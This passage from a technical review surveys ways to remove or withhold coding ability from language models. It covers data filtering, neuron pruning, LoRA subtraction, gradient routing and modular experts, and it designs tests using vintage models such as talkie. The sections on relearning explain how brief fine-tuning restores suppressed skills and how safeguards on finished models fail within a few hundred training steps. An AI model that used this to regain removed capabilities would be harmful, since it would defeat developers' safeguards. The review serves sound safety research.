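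Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make the effects of filtering last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. At a billion parameters, the model then needed 2.1 million tokens of text to catch up, instead of 100,000, and its general performance changed little. The method reduced performance in biology more than document filtering alone did, though much less than it reduced performance in medicine. A developer could use removed programs in the same way, but making a model worse at predicting code might also make it worse at the structured mathematics that looks like code.

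### Filtering text about weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested filtering on knowledge that is actually dangerous. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on data with documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

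On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7 per cent to 30.8. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, general knowledge, chemistry and biology, or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. This shows that a developer can remove a narrow subject without affecting programming. Removing programming is a much bigger job because there is more ability to remove. The unfiltered model scored only about nine points above guessing on the weapons questions, while a good model trained on code solves more than nine in ten of the easier Python problems.

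Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on documents written by language models, and a large model with written instructions on what to flag did best. But when they combined it with their smaller, specially trained classifier, the filter did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons at all. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike real training data. A code filter that does well on neat examples from GitHub could fail in the same way on forum posts, scanned textbooks and half-finished snippets. The only reliable check is to train a model on the filtered data, and a developer can start with a small one, which takes little compute.

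### Does this carry over to code?

Filtering should work at least as well for code as for medicine in one respect, because most code is easier to recognise than medical text. Its punctuation and layout are distinctive, and program files usually have names that identify the programming language. The results of Aryabumi and colleagues and of Hassid and colleagues also suggest that a model learns very little programming without code in its training data.

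The main difference between medicine and programming is that medicine consists largely of facts a model cannot work out by reasoning. A model that has never read which bacterium causes botulism, for example, can only guess. Programming includes some facts of this kind, such as the names of commands and library functions. But the ideas behind a program, such as repeating a step until a condition holds or storing a result for later, also appear in recipes, board-game rules and long division. Filtering out code therefore removes the notation but leaves most of these ideas in the training data. A user could restore the notation for a simple language by pasting a few pages into a request, but could not restore medical knowledge this way.

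Compute slowdown is a poor guide to whether a model can program, because much of what makes code predictable is convention, such as the usual names for variables and the order in which programmers load libraries. A filtered model would predict these conventions badly and so show a large slowdown, but it might still be able to solve a programming problem after a short explanation of the language.

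Scale may also affect filtering differently for programming than for medicine. Filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, averaging over cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp. They suggest that small models gain mostly general language skills from any text, whereas larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject, so they lose more when that subject is missing. But larger models also reason better, which in programming could make up for some of what they never read. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility even for knowledge, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from examples in a request. I think this is more likely for programming than for anything they tested.

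The effect on related skills is also uncertain. Filtering out medicine did little harm to performance in biology, but a developer who filters out code wants to keep mathematics, which shares algorithms, formal notation and some of the best-structured explanations with code. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted skill overlaps heavily with wanted ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

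A literature search found no experiment that filtered code out of the training data and used mathematics as the retain domain. Roland and colleagues come closest. They filtered out Lisp but kept 2.4 billion tokens of other programming languages in the training data of their 800-million-parameter model, so they tested the removal of one language rather than of programming as a whole. They also give no separate result for Lisp. *Reveal and Release* (2025) uses Python exercises as the material to forget and GSM8K word problems as the material to retain, but it uses unlearning instead of filtering. One method cut the share of Python exercises solved from 69 to 21 per cent without lowering the GSM8K score. Another cut it to 7 per cent, but the GSM8K score fell from 74 to 55.

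Rathi and Radford's design would suit the missing experiment well. Researchers could train models of several sizes on unfiltered data, on data without documents that contain code, and on data without code tokens. They could then test the models on mathematics, and on programming with and without a short guide to the programming language. I expect token filtering to reduce mathematics scores only slightly, since it keeps the explanations around the code. I also expect the guide to help the larger models much more than the smaller ones, so filtering would become less effective at limiting programming ability just as models become capable enough for it to matter.

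## Removing coding ability from inside the model

Filtering requires training a new model from scratch. A developer who already has a good model may prefer to remove its coding ability, and a developer about to train one may want the option to switch coding off for some users. Researchers have brought a finished model's score on short Python exercises close to zero, but its arithmetic also got worse, and they did not test how easily the model could regain its coding ability. Methods that confine a skill to a removable part of the model during training look more durable, but researchers have so far used them only on subjects such as biology and Spanish, and on at most a single programming language.

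These experiments also provide evidence on whether coding and reasoning share a mechanism. Zhao and colleagues only observed which experts were active during coding and mathematics. Deleting part of a model and measuring what it can still do tests this more directly.

### Deleting the neurons that respond to code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, chose coding as their test case because it is a powerful skill with plenty of good data. Their method, selective pruning, works on neurons, the small units inside each layer that produce a number (an activation) for every token. It has four steps:

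1. Run the model on code from GitHub and on ordinary text, and record each neuron's activations.
2. Give each neuron a score, which is high if the neuron responds more to code than to text.
3. Delete the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest scores by setting their weights to zero.
4. Measure the remaining neurons again and repeat.

The score is

score = average size of activation on code / (average size of activation on text + ε)

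where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on text scores 3. One that averages 0.9 on both scores only 1, so it survives longer even though it responds more strongly to code. Measuring again after each deletion matters because other parts of a model sometimes take over the work of a deleted part.

Pruning the largest model tested from Meta's OPT family, which has 6.7 billion parameters, first cut the accuracy of its next-token predictions by about 35 per cent on code and 5 per cent on ordinary text. Further pruning brought the losses to about 80 and 20 per cent. These losses are relative to the model's original accuracy. For example, the 1.3-billion-parameter version starts by predicting 70 per cent of code tokens and 51 per cent of text tokens correctly, so losses of 80 and 20 per cent would leave it at about 14 and 41 per cent.

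Pochinkov and Schoots compared four families of models by the widest gap that pruning opened between the loss on code and the loss on text, in percentage points:

| Model | Trained with dropout | Gap when deleting feed-forward neurons | Gap when deleting attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa 355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica 1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
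| Pythia 1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Code was hardest to separate from text in Pythia, at least among the feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest this is because Pythia was trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. They had expected the opposite, since dropout should make a model more likely to store spare copies of a skill. The explanation is uncertain because the four families also differ in their training data and design. RoBERTa, for example, fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

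The method separated Python from other programming languages less well than it separated code from ordinary text. We would expect this if similar skills share more neurons.

Next-token accuracy is a crude measure of coding ability. Many tokens in a program, such as brackets and line breaks, are easy to guess, but a single wrong token can stop the program from working. A model that has lost 35 per cent of its accuracy on code may therefore be unable to write a working program. Next-token accuracy is also a crude measure of the skills to be kept, because a small drop on ordinary text could mean a slightly worse style or a serious loss of reasoning. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test mathematics or planning after removing coding ability.

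### Do coding and mathematics use the same neurons?

Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried selective pruning on newer models in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, using Python exercises from MBPP to represent coding and word problems from GSM8K to represent mathematics. Pruning away mathematics worked well and left coding intact. When they tried to prune away coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01 per cent of their neurons, which is fewer than 50 in Llama 3 8B.

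They think this is probably because coding and mathematics share neurons. They also examined two neurons in a small Gemma model. Both responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets, and also responded to numbers.

This is weak evidence that coding and mathematics share neurons. If they did, pruning away mathematics should have damaged coding as well. A model that produces nonsense has also lost much more than mathematics. Pochinkov and Schoots saw a similar collapse when they pruned Llama 2 to make it less toxic. After two rounds of deleting 0.5 per cent of its neurons, the model scored zero on the general knowledge test MMLU. They suspected that they had deleted a few neurons that had very large activations and that the whole model depended on. The same thing may have happened when Li and colleagues pruned away coding. Deleting the same neurons one at a time would show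 whether any of them affects coding and mathematics but not, say, history.

Li and colleagues propose two alternatives to deletion. Neuron Adjust keeps every neuron but changes activations that look more typical of coding than of mathematics. Key Space Detection, which worked better, records the range of each neuron's activations on MBPP coding problems. When a new request produces activations inside all these ranges, the system stops and returns the message "Your query is not valid." For most of the skills they tested, Key Space Detection cut performance on the target skill by more than 80 per cent and on other skills by less than 10 per cent.

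Key Space Detection blocks requests but leaves the coding ability intact, so anyone who has the model's weights can switch off the check. It works because coding and mathematics questions produce clearly different activity in the model. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, activity ranges wide enough to include nearly all the GSM8K questions included none of the MBPP ones. But the questions also differ in wording and in the kind of answer they ask for, and the model could use the same parts to answer both.

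### Subtracting coding ability

The coding experiment in *Reveal and Release* changes the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct, using forget data that the model wrote itself. The researchers gave it problems from MBPP and searched for instructions that made its solutions both correct and varied. This produced 1,009 programs, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original set. The idea is that a model's own programs reflect its knowledge better than programs written by others.

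They then trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, on these programs while keeping the original weights fixed. Adding the LoRA to the model would make it more likely to write such programs, so they subtracted it instead. To repair the damage to mathematics, they trained another LoRA on GSM8K's training problems and added it. Finally, they subtracted a new coding LoRA:

final weights = original weights − 4C₀ + M₁ − 0.4C₁

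where C₀ and C₁ are the coding LoRAs and M₁ is the mathematics one. These are the percentages of problems solved after each step. MBPP+ uses the same kind of exercises as MBPP but has 35 times as many tests, so it catches more faulty programs.

| Step | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| Subtract coding | 5.3 | 4.5 | 59.6 |
| Add mathematics | 10.6 | 8.5 | 68.2 |
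| Subtract coding again | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.1 |

The scores fit a test of 378 exercises, of which the final model solved one. It also lost about nine points in arithmetic.

Training on mathematics doubled the MBPP score, from about 20 exercises to 40. Coding and mathematics may share a mechanism, so that repairing one partly repairs the other. Or the first subtraction may have damaged something more general, such as the ability to follow instructions, which any further training would have helped restore. Training on history questions at the same point would help distinguish these explanations.

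The researchers also measured how much the coding and mathematics LoRAs changed the model's weights in the same directions. The average similarity was 0.04, where identical directions would score about 0.35. Yet subtracting the coding LoRA alone lowered the GSM8K score by almost 15 points. Two skills can therefore be hard to separate even when they correspond to quite different changes in the weights.

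Here is how the method compares with others:

| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| DPO (training on preferred responses) | 69.8 | 58.5 | 74.5 |
| RMU (scrambling internal activity on code) | 20.6 | 15.9 | 74.6 |
| Ext-Sub (a more selective subtraction) | 6.6 | 5.0 | 55.3 |
| One subtraction, using existing solutions | 1.9 | 1.3 | 65.2 |
| *Reveal and Release* | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.1 |

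The original model's MBPP score differs between the two sets of results, and the paper does not explain why. Using the model's own programs removed little more coding ability than a single subtraction using existing solutions. The simpler method also preserved just as much arithmetic ability, without the extra training on GSM8K.

RMU gives the most encouraging result for keeping mathematics, but the model still solves one exercise in five, so it can clearly still program.

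GSM8K is a lenient test of what the model retained, because its problems are grade-school arithmetic and the researchers used its training problems to repair the model. When they repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, the MBPP score fell from 52.6 to zero while the GSM8K score rose from 37.6 to 44.1. Losing the ability to code is unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic, so the rise probably comes from training on similar problems. Neither experiment shows what happened to harder mathematics, planning or general knowledge.

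Both coding tests are also narrow, because they use short Python exercises like those in the forget data. A model could fail all of them and still be able to read code, write JavaScript or describe an algorithm in English.

### Training a skill into a removable part

Separating skills should be easier if the developer controls where the model stores them. At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks or weakens some of these changes depending on the text, so that the model learns unwanted material mostly in a chosen set of weights. Token filtering instead prevents the model from learning that material at all.

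They removed a topic from a model in three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand:** add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. **Route:** train the model on everything, but when it reads the unwanted material, reduce or reverse the learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. **Ablate:** delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

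The first target was children's stories that mention trees or forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed the topic better than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining.

Cloud and colleagues also tried removing virology from a 700-million-parameter model. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting this group raised the model's prediction loss by 1.69 on biology papers and 1.94 on general web pages, so it initially harmed ordinary text more. They then trained the model briefly on web pages and retrained it on two of the biology papers, after which the remaining increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for web pages. The model was still worse at predicting biology papers when they left the 20 routed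 tokens out of the test, so the deleted neurons had also learned related material.

In what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, neurons that have specialised in a topic help to predict other text about it, including unlabelled text. This reduces the model's errors on that text, so the rest of the model learns less from it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treat each piece of text according to its label:

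| Text | What the training software does | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Runs the whole model, but cancels changes to the ordinary weights | Reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | Switches off the reserved weights | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | Trains normally | Both |

During training, the reserved weights are switched off for some of the wanted text, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the reserved weights are set to zero.

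They tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. Even when 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled, the model left after removal knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of performance on other subjects, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation.

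Roland and colleagues come closest to testing this approach on code. Their method, GRAM, gives each of four unwanted domains, including Lisp, its own small module. Averaged over the four domains, switching off modules had about the same effect as filtering the training data when all the data had labels. When only half the data had labels, it worked much better than filtering. With its modules off, the GRAM model predicted the unwanted text only as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through. The developer can also switch each module on or off separately, so one training run with four modules provides 16 versions of the model. This would suit Shah and colleagues' proposal to give only approved users the version with a dangerous skill.

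However, Lisp made up only 0.25 per cent of the training data, so putting all of programming in a module would be a much harder test.

It would also force developers to decide what to do with anything useful that the model learns from code. A setting in GRAM controls how often text from an unwanted domain can also change the main part of the model. On children's stories, raising this setting from never to always improved performance on wanted topics from the equivalent of 90 per cent of an ordinary training run to 97 per cent. But performance on the unwanted topics, with their modules switched off, also rose, from 69 per cent to 89 per cent. If code teaches general reasoning, raising the setting could preserve more of that benefit, but would probably preserve more of the coding ability too.

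### Models built from separate modules

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. Without changing that model, they then trained a separate module, or expert, on each of seven other collections, including code and mathematics. They combined the public model and the experts into one mixture-of-experts model. Only the code expert learned from the code collection, so leaving it out removes everything the system learned from that collection.

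They also measured how well models trained on a single collection did on their own. The reasoning column is BBH, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench:

| Model | Mathematics | Python | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text only | 8.2 | 1.1 | 35.7 |
| Trained further on code | 6.0 | 21.0 | 38.1 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 53.1 | 15.8 | 45.6 |
| All eight experts combined | 48.5 | 17.2 | 46.4 |

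Training on fifty billion tokens of code did not improve the model's mathematics and improved its reasoning by only 2.4 points. But training only on code also made the model forget a lot, and its average on nine multiple-choice tests fell from 68.7 to 40.5. This forgetting may have hidden some of the benefit of code.

A bigger problem for removing coding is that the mathematics model's Python score is three-quarters as high as the code model's, so a system without the code expert could probably still program. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on mathematics barely changed Python scores. The difference may come from the data, since collections of mathematical web pages and problem sets often include worked solutions in code. A developer would have to filter that code out of the mathematics collection, and a modular design doesn't make this easier.

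When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the system got worse at writing news stories, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. They don't report a similar test for the code expert, so the effect of removing it on mathematics is unknown. The loss in mathematics would probably be small, since the mathematics model did better at mathematics on its own than the combined system did.

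### Why a suppressed skill often returns

A model can fail every coding test and still contain most of what it needs to program. Unlearning methods such as RMU train a model until it handles the unwanted material badly. The quickest way to do this is often to disrupt the model's access to a skill while leaving most of the skill in place. A little further training can then restore access.

A small amount of retraining can restore much of what unlearning removed. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, retraining on 64 stories undid most of RMU's effect. Roland and colleagues tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. In their tests on children's stories, the treated model's performance on the unwanted topics was initially equivalent to 84 per cent of an ordinary training run. Fine-tuning on 128 short passages from each topic raised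 this to 98 per cent. The same fine-tuning raised filtered models only from 78 per cent to 87.

Pruning deletes part of the model, but once training has spread a skill across the model, it is hard to find every part the skill uses. The parts that remain make the skill easier to relearn with further training. Cloud and colleagues cite Lo and colleagues (2024), who found that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly.

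Neither of the experiments that removed coding ability measured relearning. Pochinkov and Schoots thought it would take too many resources, and *Reveal and Release* reports only the scores immediately after removal. Despite its near-zero MBPP score, the model in *Reveal and Release* might therefore be able to program again after training on a few dozen examples.

Gradient routing should last longer because it keeps most of the skill out of the other weights from the start. Shilov and colleagues tested this by retraining their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

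| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so after gradient masking, the model needed about two-thirds as much text to relearn the subject as it was first trained on. That is close to Shah and colleagues' gold standard, which is that restoring a skill takes about as much effort as creating it. But programming depends less on facts than biology does, so a model that reasons well may need far less text to relearn it.

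## Testing whether a model cannot program, and how fast it learns to

A model that scores zero on a coding test may be unable to program, or it may need only a worked example or a few hours of training. A tester can find out which by giving the model increasing help and noting when it starts to succeed. No published study appears to have done this in full with a model trained without code. The closest evidence comes from talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, and from models trained without text related to biological weapons. This evidence suggests that a weak model needs a great deal of instruction before it can write useful programs, but it provides little information about strong models.

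### Why a low score is not enough

HumanEval gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. To a model that has never seen Python, a line such as `def count_vowels(s: str):` is an odd string of abbreviations, and nothing shows that the answer should be in the same notation. The model might continue in English and score zero, even if it could explain how to count vowels. One finished example might be enough to change that.

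A model whose skill unlearning has only suppressed might also score zero, but it would respond very differently to further training.

Scores can also be too high. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where random guessing gets 25. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. A multiple-choice test of reading code would need the same filtering. HumanEval avoids this by running the programs a model writes, but a model can still pass some HumanEval problems by copying a similar program and changing one detail.

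### The checks, in order

Each of these checks gives the model more help than the one before:

| Check | What the model receives | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts | The problem alone, 100 times or more | It can already program, though unreliably |
| Worked examples | A few finished programs | It can pick up the notation from examples |
| A manual | The rules of a programming language | It can write programs by following rules |
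| Further training | Anything from a hundred programs to many thousands | How much training the skill takes |

The easiest check is to have the model attempt each problem many times and score the results with the pass@k formula. A model that fails a problem 100 times could still have a 3 per cent chance of solving it on each attempt, since a model with that chance would fail all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if it fails 100 attempts at every one of HumanEval's 164 problems, its average chance of success per attempt is very probably below 0.02 per cent.

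Worked examples make copying easier, so the tester should also score a simple script that makes random small changes to the same examples. A model that does no better than the script has not learned to program from the examples.

For the manual, the tester could invent a tiny language. Suppose `put 0 in n` stores a number, `add 1 to n` increases it, and `repeat 10` runs the lines that follow ten times, down to the word `end`. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the model would have to write something like this:

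```
put 0 in n
put 0 in total
repeat 10
    add 1 to n
    add n to total
end
```

The total comes to 55. Neither the filtered model nor its unfiltered twin has seen this language, so the comparison no longer depends on which model has memorised Python. If the twin still does much better, it learned something more general than notation from other programming languages.

Further training comes last because it takes the most work and changes the model. A single score at the end doesn't show how fast a model learned, so it is better to test both models during training, say after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and compare how many examples each needs to reach the same score.

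The unfiltered twin should go through every check too. If both models fail, the problems are too hard for models of that size, and the result is not evidence about the filter. If the filtered model starts at zero and the twin at 40 per cent, but the filtered model reaches 40 per cent after training on 1,000 examples, the filter has delayed that level of skill by 1,000 examples, which someone could collect in an afternoon.

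### A model whose reading stops in 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. It stops at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Language models trained on old text like this are called "vintage" models. Talkie's training data should contain no programs, and no tutorials or forum posts about programming, because nobody had yet built a digital computer.

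For comparison, Talkie's developers trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Talkie did about as well as this model on tests of language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on tests of knowledge, partly because some questions concern things nobody knew in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

The numeracy result is encouraging for anyone who wants to leave code out, but it is weak evidence on what code contributes. The twin was trained only on whatever code appears on ordinary web pages, far less than most developers include. The two models' training data also differ in everything else people have written since 1930, so if talkie had done much worse, the missing code would have been only one of many possible reasons.

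Poor scanning is another. Every document had to be converted from a printed page, and the usual software makes many mistakes. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, stray symbols break up words in almost every line. In controlled experiments, models trained on such text learned 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer scanning software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts into old documents. Scanning errors may have harmed talkie's programming especially, because programs depend on exact punctuation.

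Some later text also got through the filter, such as misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name the American president in 1936 and several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A modern introduction is unlikely to contain Python, but a few misdated technical books could, so a study of programming with talkie would need to search its training data for code first.

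### How capable is talkie?

Talkie is a poor stand-in for a broadly capable model without code. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared it with other models, including their own TypewriterLM, which they trained on text from 1700 to 1913. These are the percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly:

| Model | Parameters | Easy school science | Harder school science | Plausible endings (HellaSwag) |
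|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, from 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie scores slightly higher than a much smaller model from 2019 and 16 to 22 points lower than a small modern one. Some questions are probably unfair to a model whose training text ends in 1930, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap with the modern model.

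*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that the version of talkie tuned for conversation did poorly even on fill-in-the-blank questions. It did better at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting, where it beat the other open models tested.

A larger vintage model would be a much better test. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one they expected to match GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of this kind. TypewriterLM came out after talkie but is smaller and weaker.

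### Learning Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval to a series of vintage models of increasing size and to their web-trained twins. They combined the first two checks by including several randomly chosen Python functions as examples in each prompt and giving each model 100 attempts at every problem.

The vintage models solved a few problems, but far fewer than their twins did. Levine and colleagues show the scores only in a chart whose scale ends at 25 per cent, so even the best twin can't have solved much more than a quarter of the problems. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily as training computation increased roughly a thousandfold.

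All their correct answers were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting case, a cipher, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, going back to the start after z. The model had to write the function that decodes it.

With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, y is 24. Adding 5 gives 29, and the remainder after dividing by 26 is 3, which is d. To decode d, the program has to subtract 5, which gives −2, and take the remainder again. In Python that remainder is 24, or y. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed `+ 5` to `- 5`. That happens to be enough in Python, but in some other languages the remainder would be −2 and the same program would fail.

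Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, since ciphers of this kind are ancient and books from before 1931 explain them. But with 100 attempts, luck is a serious possibility. If the model just copied the function and made one of 20 equally likely small changes each time, it would make the right change at least once in 100 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. To rule this out, a tester could compare how often the model swaps the sign when asked to decode a message and when given other tasks. If it swaps the sign much more often when decoding, it has probably connected the word "decode" with that change.

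These results suggest that a model at this level of general ability cannot learn to program from a few pages of instruction. Talkie had probably read plenty of recipes and explanations of long division, but it still could not turn such ideas into a program of several lines. The upward trend leaves open how a much stronger model would do. But the twins' low scores suggest that most of HumanEval was too hard for models this weak, whatever they had read.

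### Training talkie to repair software

In May 2026, a developer who publishes as ricdomolm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face released *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder*, versions of the two models with further training in programming. Each had trained on 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent repairing software. The transcripts came from SWE-smith, a method developed by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and Alibaba that creates realistic bugs in real projects. Such transcripts show a model how to search files, run terminal commands, edit code and write tests.

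ricdomolm then tested both models on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked:

| Model | Tasks solved in each run | Average | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 20 | 4.48% |
| Web-trained twin | 31, 23, 23 | 25.7 | 5.75% |

Although talkie had probably never seen a line of code, it learned to fix about one bug in 22 and solved more than three-quarters as many tasks as its twin. As a guide to the difficulty, Claude 2 solved 4.8 per cent of the original SWE-bench in 2023, even though it was told which files to edit. This doesn't mean talkie is as capable as Claude 2, which had no special training for the test and could not try out commands.

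The gap between talkie and the twin may be chance. Two of the twin's three runs did no better than talkie's best two. In six of the 56 ways to divide the eight scores into a group of three and a group of five, the group of three leads by at least as much as the twin did. The runs also only repeat the test on the same trained models, and training each model again might change the scores more than repeating the test does.

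Both scores are so low that the near-tie says little about the value of having seen code. Perhaps neither model could follow a long repair, and both solved only the few tasks with a very simple fix. Models that had learned a lot of code in pretraining did much better after similar training. One comparison comes from *mini-coder*, an earlier project by the same developer, and another from *Training Data for Coding Assistants*, an article about SWE-smith:

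| Model before the repair training | Parameters | Transcripts | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 100,000 | 4.5% |
| Web-trained twin | 13 billion | 100,000 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 400,000 | 18.6% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 400,000 | 26.8% |
| A model specialised in code | 32 billion | 5,000 | 40.2% |

The smallest Qwen3 model has about an eighth as many parameters as talkie but solved four times the share of tasks. It had four times as many transcripts and was better at most other things, so its training on code explains only part of the difference. The 32-billion-parameter model solved about nine times as many tasks as talkie with a twentieth as many transcripts. A fair twin for talkie would have had the usual 10 to 30 per cent of code in its training data, and the gap between the two would probably have been much wider.

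A repair can also pass the automated tests and still be bad. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers judge AI-written repairs. The share they would have accepted was on average about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. METR tested much stronger models, but some of talkie's 20 successes may also be repairs that no maintainer would accept.

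The 400,000 transcripts in *mini-coder* came to about 5.5 billion tokens. At the same average length, 100,000 transcripts would come to about 1.4 billion tokens, the equivalent of 14,000 novels. That is far more than a few pages of a manual, but it is only half a per cent of the text talkie had already been trained on, and a company or a university could easily do that much training.

This figure also gives a rough idea of how much training it takes to create programming skill from scratch, the baseline in Shah and colleagues' gold standard. More than a billion tokens of demonstrations gave talkie a very limited ability to repair software. Scores from earlier in its training would be more useful than the final one, because talkie might have reached 4 per cent after the first 10,000 transcripts and barely improved afterwards. Earlier scores would also show whether the twin learned faster at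 the start, when a head start should be easiest to see.

### How long filtered models resist further training

Talkie's developers left out everything written after 1930. A developer who filters out only one subject has a different problem, because the model still trains on a lot of closely related text. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI trained 6.9-billion-parameter models without text related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. EleutherAI trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the remaining text for the filtered models to make up for what was removed.

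In one test, each model scored every possible answer separately, without the other answers in the prompt. The filtered models did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the twin on general knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then trained the models on scientific papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than models with such safeguards in almost every test, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that medical knowledge is harder to restore after filtering than after unlearning.

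These results seem to conflict with those of Glarou and Jaggi, whose document-filtered model caught up on medicine after only 100,000 tokens. But that model was tested only on predicting medical articles, which depends partly on style, while EleutherAI's models were tested on answering questions. A test of relearned programming should therefore run the model's programs, because a model could become good at predicting code and still write programs that fail.

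EleutherAI's experiment took about 17 hours on two chips. That is more than in the other studies the team compared, but a determined group could easily continue for weeks.

Training a model on unrelated text can also reveal a skill that is hidden rather than missing. When EleutherAI trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the missing subject, the filtered models' scores on that subject did not change. Models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on a subject, quickly recovered the knowledge. If a model regained its programming skill after training on history articles, most of that skill must have been there before that training.

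Another EleutherAI experiment suggests that a model's score on a relearning test can rise without the model having learned the missing subject. The researchers rewrote papers on that subject to contain false information and trained models on them, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. The filtered models' scores often went up. False facts can't teach true ones, so the team suspects that text in the right style helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. For programming, a tester could train one copy of a model on working programs and another on problems paired with the wrong solutions. If both copies improve equally, they have learned how to lay out an answer but not how to solve the problem.

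### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

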